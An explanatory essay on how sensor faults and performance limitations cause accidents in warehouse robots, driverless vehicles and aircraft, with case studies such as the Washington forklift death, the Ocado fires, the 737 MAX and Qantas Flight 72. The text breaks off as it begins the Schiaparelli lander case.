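# Sensor Failures in Automated Machines and What They Imply for Autonomous AI

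## How a sensor reading becomes a movement

Warehouse robots, self-parking cars, driverless taxis and aircraft autopilots all depend on sensors, which turn light, sound, radio waves or motion into electrical signals. A computer uses those signals to work out what is around the machine, decides what to do, and drives the motors, brakes or control surfaces. If the signals are wrong, or the computer misinterprets them, the machine can run into a wall or a person even if every motor follows its commands exactly. Investigators, manufacturers and laboratories have documented such failures for decades. Their findings are also relevant to newer AI systems that act on their own, because these systems also choose each step based on the result of the previous one.

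### From echo to brake

In an invented example, a self-parking car is reversing at one metre per second, a slow walking pace, towards a concrete pillar 1.5 metres behind its bumper. An ultrasonic sensor in the bumper emits a pulse of sound too high for people to hear. The pulse travels three metres, to the pillar and back, at about 340 metres per second, so the echo arrives roughly nine milliseconds later. The sensor measures only this delay and the strength of the echo, neither of which identifies the object as a pillar.

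Perception turns raw signals into an estimate of what is where. The computer converts the echo's delay into a distance, compares it with the neighbouring sensors, the camera and the last few echoes, and estimates that there is a solid object 1.5 metres behind the car, slightly to the left. The system then predicts what will happen next. A pillar stays still, so at its present speed the car will reach it in a second and a half, but with a child or another car the system would also have to estimate where they are heading. The system then chooses an action, such as braking to stop 30 centimetres short, and converts it into a command for the brakes and the steering. The car slows, the next echo returns sooner because the object is closer, and the process repeats.

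In a closed loop, each action changes what the sensors detect next, so the machine can correct its own errors. If a car's brakes slow it less than expected, the next echo shows the gap shrinking too fast and the computer brakes harder. But the loop can correct only the errors that the next reading reveals. According to Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Parking assistance*, chains, thin glossy poles and low barriers can fall into a "signal shadow", and the warning tone may then stop when the driver expects it to become continuous. A car that parked itself using that signal alone would treat the silence as free space.

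Road vehicles need a longer chain than the one in the parking example. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, list perception, localisation (working out where the vehicle itself is), prediction, planning and control. They worry most about the handover between stages. Every stage produces an estimate with some error, and if it passes on the estimate without the error margin, the next stage treats the estimate as exact. In their example, a camera has slipped by one degree relative to the laser scanner. At 100 metres, that is a sideways shift of 1.75 metres, enough to pair a pedestrian in the image with laser points from something else. The tracking software finds a close match and gives it a small margin of error, which carries over into the prediction. The planner then accepts a gap in traffic that it should have rejected, and the error reaches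 the wheels four stages after the camera.

One program can handle several of these stages. In "end-to-end" driving systems, a neural network learns perception and planning together. *Beyond Planning* (2026) extends this joint training to control, arguing that it reduces the error that accumulates across hand-built boundaries between stages. However, such a network may leave no separate perception result for an investigator to inspect.

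### What the sensors measure

A camera measures the light that falls on each pixel. It captures colour, texture and lettering but not distance, which software has to infer from cues such as apparent size. Glare, darkness, fog and drops on the lens degrade the image. LED traffic lights flicker, so a short exposure can capture one while it is off.

Lidar times laser pulses instead of sound to build a precise three-dimensional cloud of points. Rain, fog and snow scatter the light, and Iqbal and colleagues put the chance of detecting a distant object in heavy rain or dense fog well below one half. Matos, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* that mirrors can also deflect the beam so that nothing returns, which leaves a faulty map.

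Radar does the same with radio waves and also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. It works well in darkness and fog but measures direction less precisely. Waves that bounce off walls or other vehicles can produce ghost objects, and dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

Ultrasonic sensors are cheap parking aids with a range of about two metres. Kia's *Limitations of Parking Distance Warning* lists what they may miss: ropes, small poles, sound-absorbing material such as clothes or snow, and the corners of a square column. So the sensors might detect the pillar in the example from one angle and miss it from another. They also sit low on the bumper, and Polestar's *Parking sensor detection and limitations* warns that they can miss objects that hang from above or jut out far from their supports.

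Inertial units measure only the machine's own acceleration and rotation, a hundred to a thousand times a second. When motion exceeds the unit's range, the unit saturates and its output stays at the maximum. Even within that range, a small constant bias in the acceleration reading makes the error in estimated position grow with the square of time until an outside reference corrects it. Satellite positioning usually supplies this correction, but reflected signals among tall buildings can put its distance measurements off by metres or tens of metres and still pass the receiver's routine quality checks.

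A map is a stored record of earlier measurements, and it fails when it goes out of date, for example after a builder adds a pillar or moves a kerb.

Designers combine these devices because they fail under different conditions. Radar, for example, is largely unaffected by fog that makes a camera and a lidar fail. Having a second channel that can do the job when the first fails is called redundancy, but it is easy to overestimate how much of it a machine has. Viktor (2026) points out in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* that a car with several kinds of sensor may still depend on one processor, one calibration procedure or one power supply. One event can then disable all the sensors, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

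### Six places where an error can enter

The reversing car can hit the pillar for six different reasons.

1. The sensor is faulty. Ice covers it, a knock has turned it towards the ground, or its electronics are failing.
2. There is a coverage gap, a region that no sensor observes. If the car swings its flank into the pillar, perfect rear sensors are no help. Kia names the space along the side of the car, between the front and rear side sensors, as one such region.
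3. The data arrive late. An echo that was correct 0.2 seconds ago places the pillar 20 centimetres too far away at the example's speed. At 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, a delay of only 10 milliseconds shifts an object by 0.3 metres. The sensor may be the culprit, but so may a busy network or a slow computer.
4. Perception interprets a good signal wrongly. The echo is clear and prompt, and the software dismisses it as rain.
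5. The map or some other stored state is wrong. The garage plan predates the pillar, or the computer still holds a position estimate from before the wheels slipped.
6. The system detects the pillar correctly and then does the wrong thing. It has the right distance and keeps reversing, perhaps because somebody set the stopping margin too small.

The sixth is an error in the rules that turn an estimate into an action, though people often mistake it for a perception error. After a collision, they naturally say that the car "didn't see" the pillar. If the car did register it, a better sensor would change nothing, and the rules need fixing. The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) gives the example of cruise control that follows the car ahead too closely because its designers specified the distance incompletely.

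Several of these errors can also combine. ISO 21448 uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that causes harm only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. A brake that fails after a correct command is a mechanical defect and is not on the list.

### Faults, limitations and wrong detections

A sensor fault means that a sensor is broken, blocked, misaligned or sending corrupted or late data. A performance limitation is harm that arises when every part works as built but the design cannot handle the scene. Matos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parking sensor. The sensor has failed if interference from nearby sensors gives it a wrong reading, but not if it misses an object 100 metres away, because it was built to detect objects only within two metres.

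The car industry has a separate standard for each. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards in systems free of such faults, and ISO considers the latter especially relevant to machine learning. The practical reason for the split is that the remedies differ. A self-test can find a failed sensor, and a workshop can replace it. But a working sensor in a scene it cannot handle passes every self-test, so the maker has to redesign the system or restrict the places, speeds and weather in which it may run.

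The line between faults and limitations is not clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by origin, matching hardware, calibration and software problems to the first standard and environmental problems to the second. Ice on a lidar window therefore counts as a limitation, although the definition above treats any blocked sensor as faulty. The machine may also fail to detect the blockage, and Polestar concedes that its cars cannot always identify an obstructed parking sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to the split because it requires engineers to keep two sets of safety work consistent. The paper also could not determine how the methods of ISO 26262 would validate a safety concept once sensor noise is present.

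Whatever the cause, a system can make two kinds of detection error. It can fail to register a real object, which is a missed detection, or register an object that is not there, which is a false detection. In another example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system makes a false detection when it mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes.

The two trade off because the software counts an echo as an obstacle only if its strength exceeds a set threshold. Suppose that echoes from the pillar's edge average three units in strength, stray echoes from rain and gravel average one, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit.

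| Threshold | Pillar echoes missed | Stray echoes taken for an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2% | 50% |
| 2 units | 16% | 16% |
| 3 units | 50% | 2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Improving this trade-off requires more information, such as a better sensor or a second reading. If the software requires two strong echoes in a row at a threshold of two units, false detections fall to about 3% and misses rise to 29%, which is a better trade-off than the bottom row of the table. Waiting for the second echo takes time, so the car travels further before it brakes. The calculation also assumes that errors in the two echoes are independent, but they may not be if both echoes come off the same wet gravel. Bad weather can worsen both errors at once. Nissan warns in an owner's manual that it may reduce the parking sensors' performance or trigger them falsely.

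The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Stopping for a puddle while parking annoys the car's owner, but braking hard for a road sign on a motorway endangers the people in the vehicles behind.

### Safe states

When a machine detects that something is wrong, it is supposed to enter a safe state. The manoeuvre that gets it there is called the fallback action. The parking car's fallback action is to stop, and its safe state is standing still. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, calls the fallback action a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and the safe state a "minimal risk condition". It defines the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

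Stopping is not always safe or possible. A car can stop on a level crossing, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on draft United Nations rules for automated driving, notes that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached its prescribed end state in an unsafe place.

A fallback also needs something to trigger it. Iqbal and colleagues describe designs that run the fallback logic on a separate small processor, so that it keeps running if the main perception computer stalls. This protects against a software crash but not against a failure to detect a pillar, because nothing then triggers a stop.

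### Kinds of evidence

Accident investigations give the most detail, sometimes down to single log entries, but each covers one event, and investigators take up only serious ones. Recall filings give the manufacturer's own account of a defect and its remedy. Injury registers and crash counts cover many cases in little detail, and their totals depend on the reporting rules. In 2026 the US road-safety agency NHTSA sought to renew its crash-reporting requirements for automated driving in a reduced form, so totals from before and after may not be comparable. Mathematical models give exact answers, but only for a machine whose properties are assumed. Experiments can isolate a single cause, but Viktor cautions that a perception test supports conclusions only within the range of data tested and does not show that the whole vehicle would fall back safely.

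## Accident investigations in warehouses and factories

### The forklift that restarted by itself

On 9 December 2015, a driverless forklift in the warehouse of a water-bottling company in Washington State stopped and sounded an alarm after its safety sensors detected an object in the way. A 45-year-old dock coordinator apparently went to clear the object and died under the raised forks. The main account is *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), by the Washington State Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Program, which studies deaths at work to prevent similar ones.

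The forklift navigated with on-board lasers and reflectors placed around the warehouse, and it had safety sensors to detect objects and people in its path. Long strips of plastic wrap, which workers called "stringers", often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. Investigators believe a stringer hung in the sensors' field and stopped the vehicle while its forks were up. The man probably bent or knelt under the forks to pull the strip away, which put his body outside the field. Once the strip was gone, the sensors detected nothing and the vehicle immediately resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. A colleague who had heard noises over the radio saw him slumped over the vehicle. It began to move again before the colleague reached it and pressed the emergency stop.

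On this account, every sensor worked as designed. The sensors detected the strip, and the field was empty after its removal. The death occurred because the sensors did not cover the space under the forks and the rule for restarting treated "nothing detected" as "safe to move".

An empty field shows only that nothing is in the space the sensors cover, and this vehicle's next movement was downwards, into a space they did not cover. The timing added to the danger, because when a person has to remove an obstruction by hand, the field clears while that person is next to the machine. A field that has just cleared after a long stop is therefore a reason to suspect that somebody is close by, but here it triggered the vehicle to move.

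The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would keep the vehicle still until somebody reset it by hand. Signs on the vehicle warned people not to stand under the raised forks, and state rules already required employers to keep workers out from under them. The investigators recommended that employers write the manufacturer's requirements into company procedures, train workers to follow them, and use refresher courses and spot checks to confirm that they do.

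All of these measures depend on a worker remembering the danger at every alarm. Other employees said that stringers often set off the alarms, and people who keep finding only loose plastic will probably come to treat an alarm as a chore. The investigators did not recommend changing the restart rule or extending the sensors' coverage to the space under the forks, though either change would probably have saved the man without relying on anyone's memory.

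The Washington State FACE Program based its account on preliminary data and did not present it as a final finding on the cause. The account mentions no witness to the moment the forks came down. The position of the man's body is an inference from the strip, the injuries and how the vehicle worked.

### Protective fields, emergency stops and restart rules

A mobile machine's protective field is the zone in which a detected object forces it to slow or stop. The field must extend beyond the machine's braking distance, so a faster vehicle needs a longer one. Many vehicles monitor the field with a laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane close to the floor. The scanner can detect an ankle but will miss a person who leans in above the plane.

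A stop of this kind is automatic, and the designer has to decide what ends it. The vehicle can restart as soon as the field is clear, after a delay and a warning signal, or only when a person presses a reset button. A person triggers an emergency stop, which then holds until a person releases it. In Washington, the worker could choose between the two kinds of stop, and the automatic one, which was more dangerous, was already in effect when he arrived.

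Designers like automatic restarts because manual resets take time. Suppose that a warehouse has 30 vehicles, that each stops ten times in an eight-hour shift, and that a worker needs two minutes to walk over and reset one. Each vehicle then stands still for 20 minutes, about 4% of the shift, and the fleet loses ten vehicle-hours. With an automatic restart five seconds after the field clears, the added delay is less than a minute per vehicle. A compromise would be to let a vehicle restart by itself after a short stop, such as when somebody walks across its path, and to require a manual reset after a long one. A long stop usually has a cause that a person has to remove, such as a strip of plastic stuck to a fork.

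The main international standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, first appeared in 2020. The current second edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), dates from June 2023 and covers automated guided vehicles, autonomous mobile robots and "bots". According to Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), the standard applies to companies that operate the vehicles as well as those that build them, and it sets a required reliability for safety functions such as braking and detecting people.

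Under the standard, whether a truck may restart automatically depends on where it is working. A white paper from the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) includes an extract from the standard, a table that classifies zones by the clearance beside and ahead of the truck and by whether the truck's detection of people is active in the direction of travel. For each combination, the table gives the maximum speed, whether floor markings or extra warnings are needed, whether there must be a stop control within 600 millimetres' reach, and whether the truck may restart automatically.

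The same table requires person detection to meet "performance level d". Performance levels run from a to e and rate how reliably a safety function works. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. This limit is demanding, but it covers only failures to perform as specified. The Washington forklift could have met it, since its sensors did what they were meant to do. The requirement also applies to detection in the direction of travel, so on its own it would not have protected a man kneeling beneath the descending forks.

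### The work area that became "free"

Incorrect software settings, like incorrect sensor readings, can cause a machine to proceed when it shouldn't. At 1:15 p.m. on 24 May 2019, a woman was sticking labels on pallets beside an automated guided vehicle at a site that handled tiles. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that it classed the area where she was working, which had previously been excluded, as "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet, dislocating and fracturing her hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reproduces this account from an abstract by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

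The error was in stored data. In a warehouse program, "free" may mean only that the vehicle is permitted to put a pallet in a location, but this vehicle operated as though it also meant that no people were there. Whoever made the change could have prevented the accident by checking the new setting against where people actually worked. Under the zone system of ISO 3691-4, the kind of space around a truck determines its speed, its warnings and whether it may restart, so an edit to the map should be checked as carefully as a change to the brakes.

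Two further defences should have been available: detection of people and an emergency stop. Detection works only if it overrides the map, and the abstract contains no information on whether the vehicle had this function, whether it was switched on, or whether the load blocked its view. A colleague tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, "but it failed", which could mean that the button did not work or that the colleague could not reach it in time. The cause of the movement is fairly clear from the one-paragraph abstract, but the failure of the defences remains unexplained.

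Even a working emergency stop offers limited protection if it stops only one vehicle. *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, another OSHA abstract in The Machine Record, describes an employee who was working on one automated guided vehicle on 12 June 2021 when a second drove up and broke his leg with its forks. Switching off the first vehicle would not have stopped the second.

### The South Korean robot and the box

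In November 2023, newspapers around the world reported that a robot had killed a man because it failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables. The accident happened at about 7:45 p.m. on 7 November at a pepper sorting and packing plant in Goseong, in the south of South Korea. The man, who was in his forties and worked for the company that installed the robots, was checking the sensor of a robot that lifted boxes onto pallets when its arm pressed him against a conveyor belt. According to KSTE (2023), an American radio station that cites the BBC, he was preparing for a test that had been postponed from 6 to 8 November because of concerns about the sensor.

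The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box, and The Korea Times (2023) carried a similar version from the news agency Yonhap. A day later, a police official rejected this explanation. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, quoted the official as saying that this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man moving near the robot while carrying a box, which the official thought had probably triggered the arm. The head of investigations at the local police station added that the machine was not an advanced robot powered by AI.

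The second version is better supported, because it refers to video and explains why the arm moved when it did. But the official who gave it was not authorised to speak and did not want to be named. All of these accounts also date from the first three days, when the police were still looking into technical defects and human error.

The two versions call for different repairs. If the sensor mistook a man for a box, a better sensor or better software might have prevented the death. If it correctly detected a box in the man's hands, better box recognition would not have helped, because the machine picked up boxes and could not take into account who was holding them. Protection would then have to come from a barrier, a second sensor for people, or a rule that the power must be cut before anyone goes near.

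An older death in Western Australia happened in much the same way. While a pallet-stacking robot at a fertiliser factory still had power, a machine operator went inside its fence and accidentally triggered a light sensor. The robot's arm moved and trapped him against steel rollers. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes an extra gate, added after the robot went into service, and a gap that people could squeeze through without setting off any safety device.

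Fixed robots like these come under another standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including its fences, gates and controls. The revision also added requirements, previously in a separate specification, for robots that share their space with people. Traditionally, when a robot is behind a fence, opening the gate stops the machine, and only somebody outside with a view of the whole cell can restart it. This solves the Washington problem, since a person inside cannot restart the machine by clearing an object.

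The arrangement is weakest during repairs, when people need to see the machine move. OSHA's abstract in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a fatal accident in the United States on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old man entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment so that he could check the result. He watched three robots complete two cycles. During the third, he stepped into the working area of one robot, which came down on his head and killed him. The operator had given the restart command deliberately, and it was correct at the time. The abstract does not indicate that the robot had any way to detect that the cell was no longer empty.

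### Fires in two automated warehouses

Reports on warehouse robots often cite two fires at Ocado, a British online grocer, as examples of robot failures. The first destroyed a warehouse in Andover, in southern England, in February 2019. Robots drove across the top of two storage grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and lifted groceries out of them. The designers did not intend people to enter the grids.

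Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) traces this fire to electrical arcing while a robot was charging, at 01:41 on 5 February. Navigation and collision played no part in starting it. Ocado blamed a battery charger fault that set fire to a plastic lid on top of a robot. According to Logistics Manager, a trade magazine, the company said that the lid "serves no practical purpose" and removed it from its other robots.

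Ocado's warehouse in Andover had a system that sampled the air for early signs of fire, but it did not detect the fire as designed. An engineer noticed the fire at 02:15, after it had been burning for 34 minutes. Staff tried to put it out, and the sprinklers came on at 02:26. Staff then turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. They turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service about an hour after the fire started. The fire burned for four days, and the building was a total loss. According to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019), Ocado said the fire cost it £100 million.

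The air-sampling equipment did not detect the fire, but the description of it as having "failed" leaves the cause uncertain. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service did not explain whether the equipment had broken down, which would be a sensor fault, or was working but received too little smoke, which would be a performance limitation. Ocado's response suggests a lack of coverage. The company announced additional local smoke detectors, and heat sensors for the room-temperature grid. The chilled grid already had heat sensors.

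The sprinklers pose the reverse problem, because an automatic system took the right action and people misread the situation and cancelled it. The fire service did not report why in its findings, but they may have believed the fire was out and wanted to limit the water damage.

It is less clear whether a faster response would have saved the building. In its July report, the fire service called the late discovery, the late call and the sprinkler shutdown contributory factors. In September, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation* (2019) called it "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented". The two findings are compatible if the second refers to what firefighters could have done once they arrived. The second finding does not establish that working detection at 01:45 would have made no difference. The service also had its own purposes in both documents. It used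 the July report to ask the fire authority to reaffirm its policy in favour of sprinklers, and the September one to assure the authority that the firefighters had acted responsibly. Some details are also unreliable, since the service put the number of robots at over 500 in July and over 1,000 in September.

The second fire, on 16 July 2021 in Erith, south-east London, did begin with moving robots. Ocado first said that the fire "appears to have been caused" by the collision of three robots on the grid, as reported in The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*. Ten days later, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gave the collision as the cause without the word "appears". Neither statement explains why the robots collided, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), last updated the day after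 the fire broke out, describes the cause as under investigation. No public explanation of the collision has come to light. A worn wheel, a lost radio link, a wrong position estimate or a bad plan could each cause such a collision, and nothing published favours any one of these.

Databases can make such a gap in the evidence look like a finding. The AI Incident Database's entry for Erith, *Incident 126*, is based on three press reports. Its automatic labels list AI as the main cause and classify the event as a "lack of capability or robustness". Anyone who counts incidents by these labels would count Erith as an AI failure, although the evidence shows only that three machines touched and a fire followed.

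The response at Erith went better than at Andover. The sprinklers came on, about 800 people left the building unhurt, and Ocado Group reported damage to less than 1% of the grid and a return to operation within two days. The company credited safety measures, many of them introduced after 2019. That is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment, and about 100 firefighters still needed more than thirteen hours to bring the fire under control.

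### Keeping AI out of the safety layer

Older warehouse vehicles follow fixed routes, while newer ones use AI to find their way around people and obstacles. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, published in the trade magazine EHS Today in July 2026, argues that this software should never decide whether a robot stops for a person. Nobody can fully predict how a learned system will behave in unusual situations, according to the article, and blind corners and misplaced ladders make such situations common in warehouses. The article recommends a separate safety layer that monitors distance, speed and emergency conditions using fixed rules that engineers can verify, and that stops the robot even when the navigation software has misread the scene or crashed.

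The 2019 pinning supports this argument. The vehicle acted on a wrong entry in its software, and an independent stop that detected people and did not rely on the map could have prevented the injury. The Washington death shows the argument's limit, because the rules that governed that restart were fixed and entirely predictable, but wrong. Separating the safety layer from the AI protects people against errors in the AI, but not against errors in the safety layer itself.

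EHS Today describes a case that no such layer would have caught. In 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital, although the robot was doing what its designers intended. The magazine recommends a risk assessment of each site before robots arrive, which the American standard R15.08 now requires of the companies that deploy them. It also points out that cutting the power does not make every machine safe. A two-legged robot weighing up to 150 pounds falls over when it loses power, perhaps onto a worker, whereas a wheeled one stays where it is. The raised forks in Washington posed a similar problem, because the vehicle was dangerous even when stationary.

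A separate safety layer slows the vehicle down, though the magazine gives no figures for this. A simple scanner cannot tell a strip of plastic from a leg, so it has to stop the vehicle for both. In a narrow aisle, the vehicle may also have to crawl because people and shelves keep entering the scanner's field. AI perception could recognise the plastic and let the vehicle continue, which would recover much of the lost time. But if the AI can cancel a stop, people's safety depends on it again. Designers can let the AI add stops or slow the vehicle, for instance before a blind corner, without weakening the safety layer, but this loses more time.

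The dispute is over whether anyone could show that AI perception is reliable enough to do the job itself. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of conventional electronics from the known rates of the components. A neural network has no such components, so the evidence would have to come largely from operation. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without one. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would take almost three and a half years, and a substantial update to the network might mean restarting the count. The case for separation is therefore strong at present, even where it takes extra time. However, it rests on the difficulty of proving reliability and does not establish which system would hit fewer people.

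### Mechanism and frequency

One well-investigated accident is enough to refute a general claim. The Washington case disproves the idea that a vehicle is safe as long as its sensors work, however many shifts pass without incident elsewhere. It also shows the order of events and where a different rule or a wider sensor field would have prevented the accident. Injury statistics rarely contain this information. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (2019), Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues gave this reason for investigating single cases, noting that worker injury data do not include details of how a robot hurt someone.

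They also explained why it is hard to tell how often such accidents happen. There was no standard code for injuries involving robots, so the Washington investigators searched the state's injury data for keywords and relied on reports from field inspectors. They could easily miss an accident that a clerk had filed under "forklift". Their investigations are also voluntary, and FACE concentrates on deaths, so there is little record of cases in which a vehicle restarts and only bruises someone.

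Even a complete list of accidents would not be enough to calculate the risk, because it would omit the times workers did the same thing unharmed. Stringers frequently stopped the forklifts in Washington, and workers had presumably pulled many of them away without harm, but nobody has published how many. Twenty harmless removals would mean the habit was extremely dangerous, while twenty thousand would mean that each removal carried a small risk and an accident was bound to happen eventually.

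The victims in these cases were often clearing, checking or otherwise working on a machine, as in Washington, in Goseong, in the robot cell in 2018 and in the 2021 accident with two vehicles. Schoonover and colleagues describe a similar case in which a worker moving the power cable of a remote-controlled demolition machine bumped the controller at his waist. The machine, which was not in emergency-stop mode, pinned him against a wall. There is good reason to expect this apparent pattern, since fences and protective fields keep other people away while repairs bring workers close. But comparing the danger of an hour of repair work with that of an hour of ordinary work near the same machines requires knowing how many hours people spend on each, and accident investigators do not collect that figure.

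## Accidents reconstructed from recorded data: aircraft, a Mars lander and driverless cars

Aircraft, spacecraft and automated cars leave better evidence than the forklift in Washington, whose movements investigators had to infer from a strip of plastic and a dead man's injuries. These machines record sensor readings, the computer's estimates and its commands with timestamps, so investigators can trace an error from one stage to the next, sometimes to within a tenth of a second. The five cases in this section, from 2008 to 2023, range from a broken sensor that nothing checked to a car that correctly detected a pedestrian, hit her, and then injured her further with a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safe.

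### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too large an angle. The aircraft had one sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

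On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) traced the loss of control to a newly fitted but faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the only source of data for MCAS. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, but the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem.

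MCAS worked as a closed loop. Lowering the nose was supposed to reduce the measured angle, and the lower reading was supposed to end the nose-down command. But a faulty sensor's reading stayed high no matter how the aircraft moved, so MCAS could push the nose down again each time the pilots raised it.

MCAS did not compare the two sensors. A large difference between them would have been reason enough to keep MCAS off, even without showing which one was wrong. Boeing relied on the pilots instead. It rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and calls for less protection. That rating assumed, in line with US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing had not examined what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, according to AirlineRatings'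 *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had also not told the pilots about MCAS, which made the repeated dives much harder to explain.

On 10 March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading from one sensor, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and activates only once for each high reading.

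### A second spike on Qantas Flight 72

Comparing sensors is not enough if the comparison has a gap. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Its flight computers compared data from three units that measured airspeed, angle of attack and other values. The times and figures come from the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of a three-year investigation.

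At 12:40:26 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of the units began to send out brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and false stall and overspeed warnings began to sound. At 12:42:27 the nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizontal. The captain immediately pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds and threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed at 12:45:08. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

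The flight computers normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. They filtered out errors with three rules:

1. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted longer than one second, they rejected that unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next reading as valid and went back to the average.

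These rules correctly handled a sudden jump, a steady drift and a single spike. They failed if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. In the reconstruction of the first dive, the true angle was 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. Two protective functions responded to this apparent stall. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by four degrees, and the other moved them by six. For 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on the elevators.

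A larger error would have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without one of the two functions.

The flight recorder did not capture the exact length of the spikes, so Airbus fed different patterns into a simulator until the elevators moved as they had on the recording. To reproduce the first dive, the second spike had to continue for about 0.4 seconds after the holding period ended. Neither turbulence nor the pilots' inputs could account for the movement, which makes the explanation convincing. The second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes, and it is less certain that this is the only pattern that fits.

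Airbus had introduced the 1.2-second rule while fixing another problem. A test flight in December 1991 exposed a weakness in an earlier filter from the A320, and engineers redesigned it. Their safety assessment of the new version recognised the danger of a nose-down command that pilots could not counteract. But the only cause they identified was two units giving the same false reading at once, which they calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They overlooked repeated spikes from one unit, partly because the unit's manufacturer had not listed them as a possible failure. The ATSB concluded that systematically testing the filter with every type of input, especially when it switched modes, would probably have revealed the flaw.

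Nobody has established why the unit failed. Its processor probably labelled the value of another measurement as angle of attack. Investigators considered a high-energy particle from the atmosphere as a possible trigger but did not have enough evidence to confirm it.

The dive was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft types. The ATSB calculated a rate of less than 3.6 per 100 million hours, which is within the range regulators accept for a "hazardous" failure, so the aircraft met its safety requirement even though the filter was defective. However, the true rate is very uncertain because the estimate rests on a single event. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 20 per 100 million hours, and the upper figure is twice the permitted maximum.

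Airbus removed the holding period and added a test for unsteady readings. If a unit fails the test, the software now excludes it for the rest of the flight. Qantas had installed the first version of the new software on all its A330s by November 2009.

### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

A check can also detect that two measurements conflict without showing which is wrong. Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) lander built to practise landing on Mars, crashed there on 19 October 2016 after its computer resolved such a conflict incorrectly. Tolker-Nielsen, who chaired the inquiry as ESA's inspector general, published its findings in *EXOMARS 2016* (2017).

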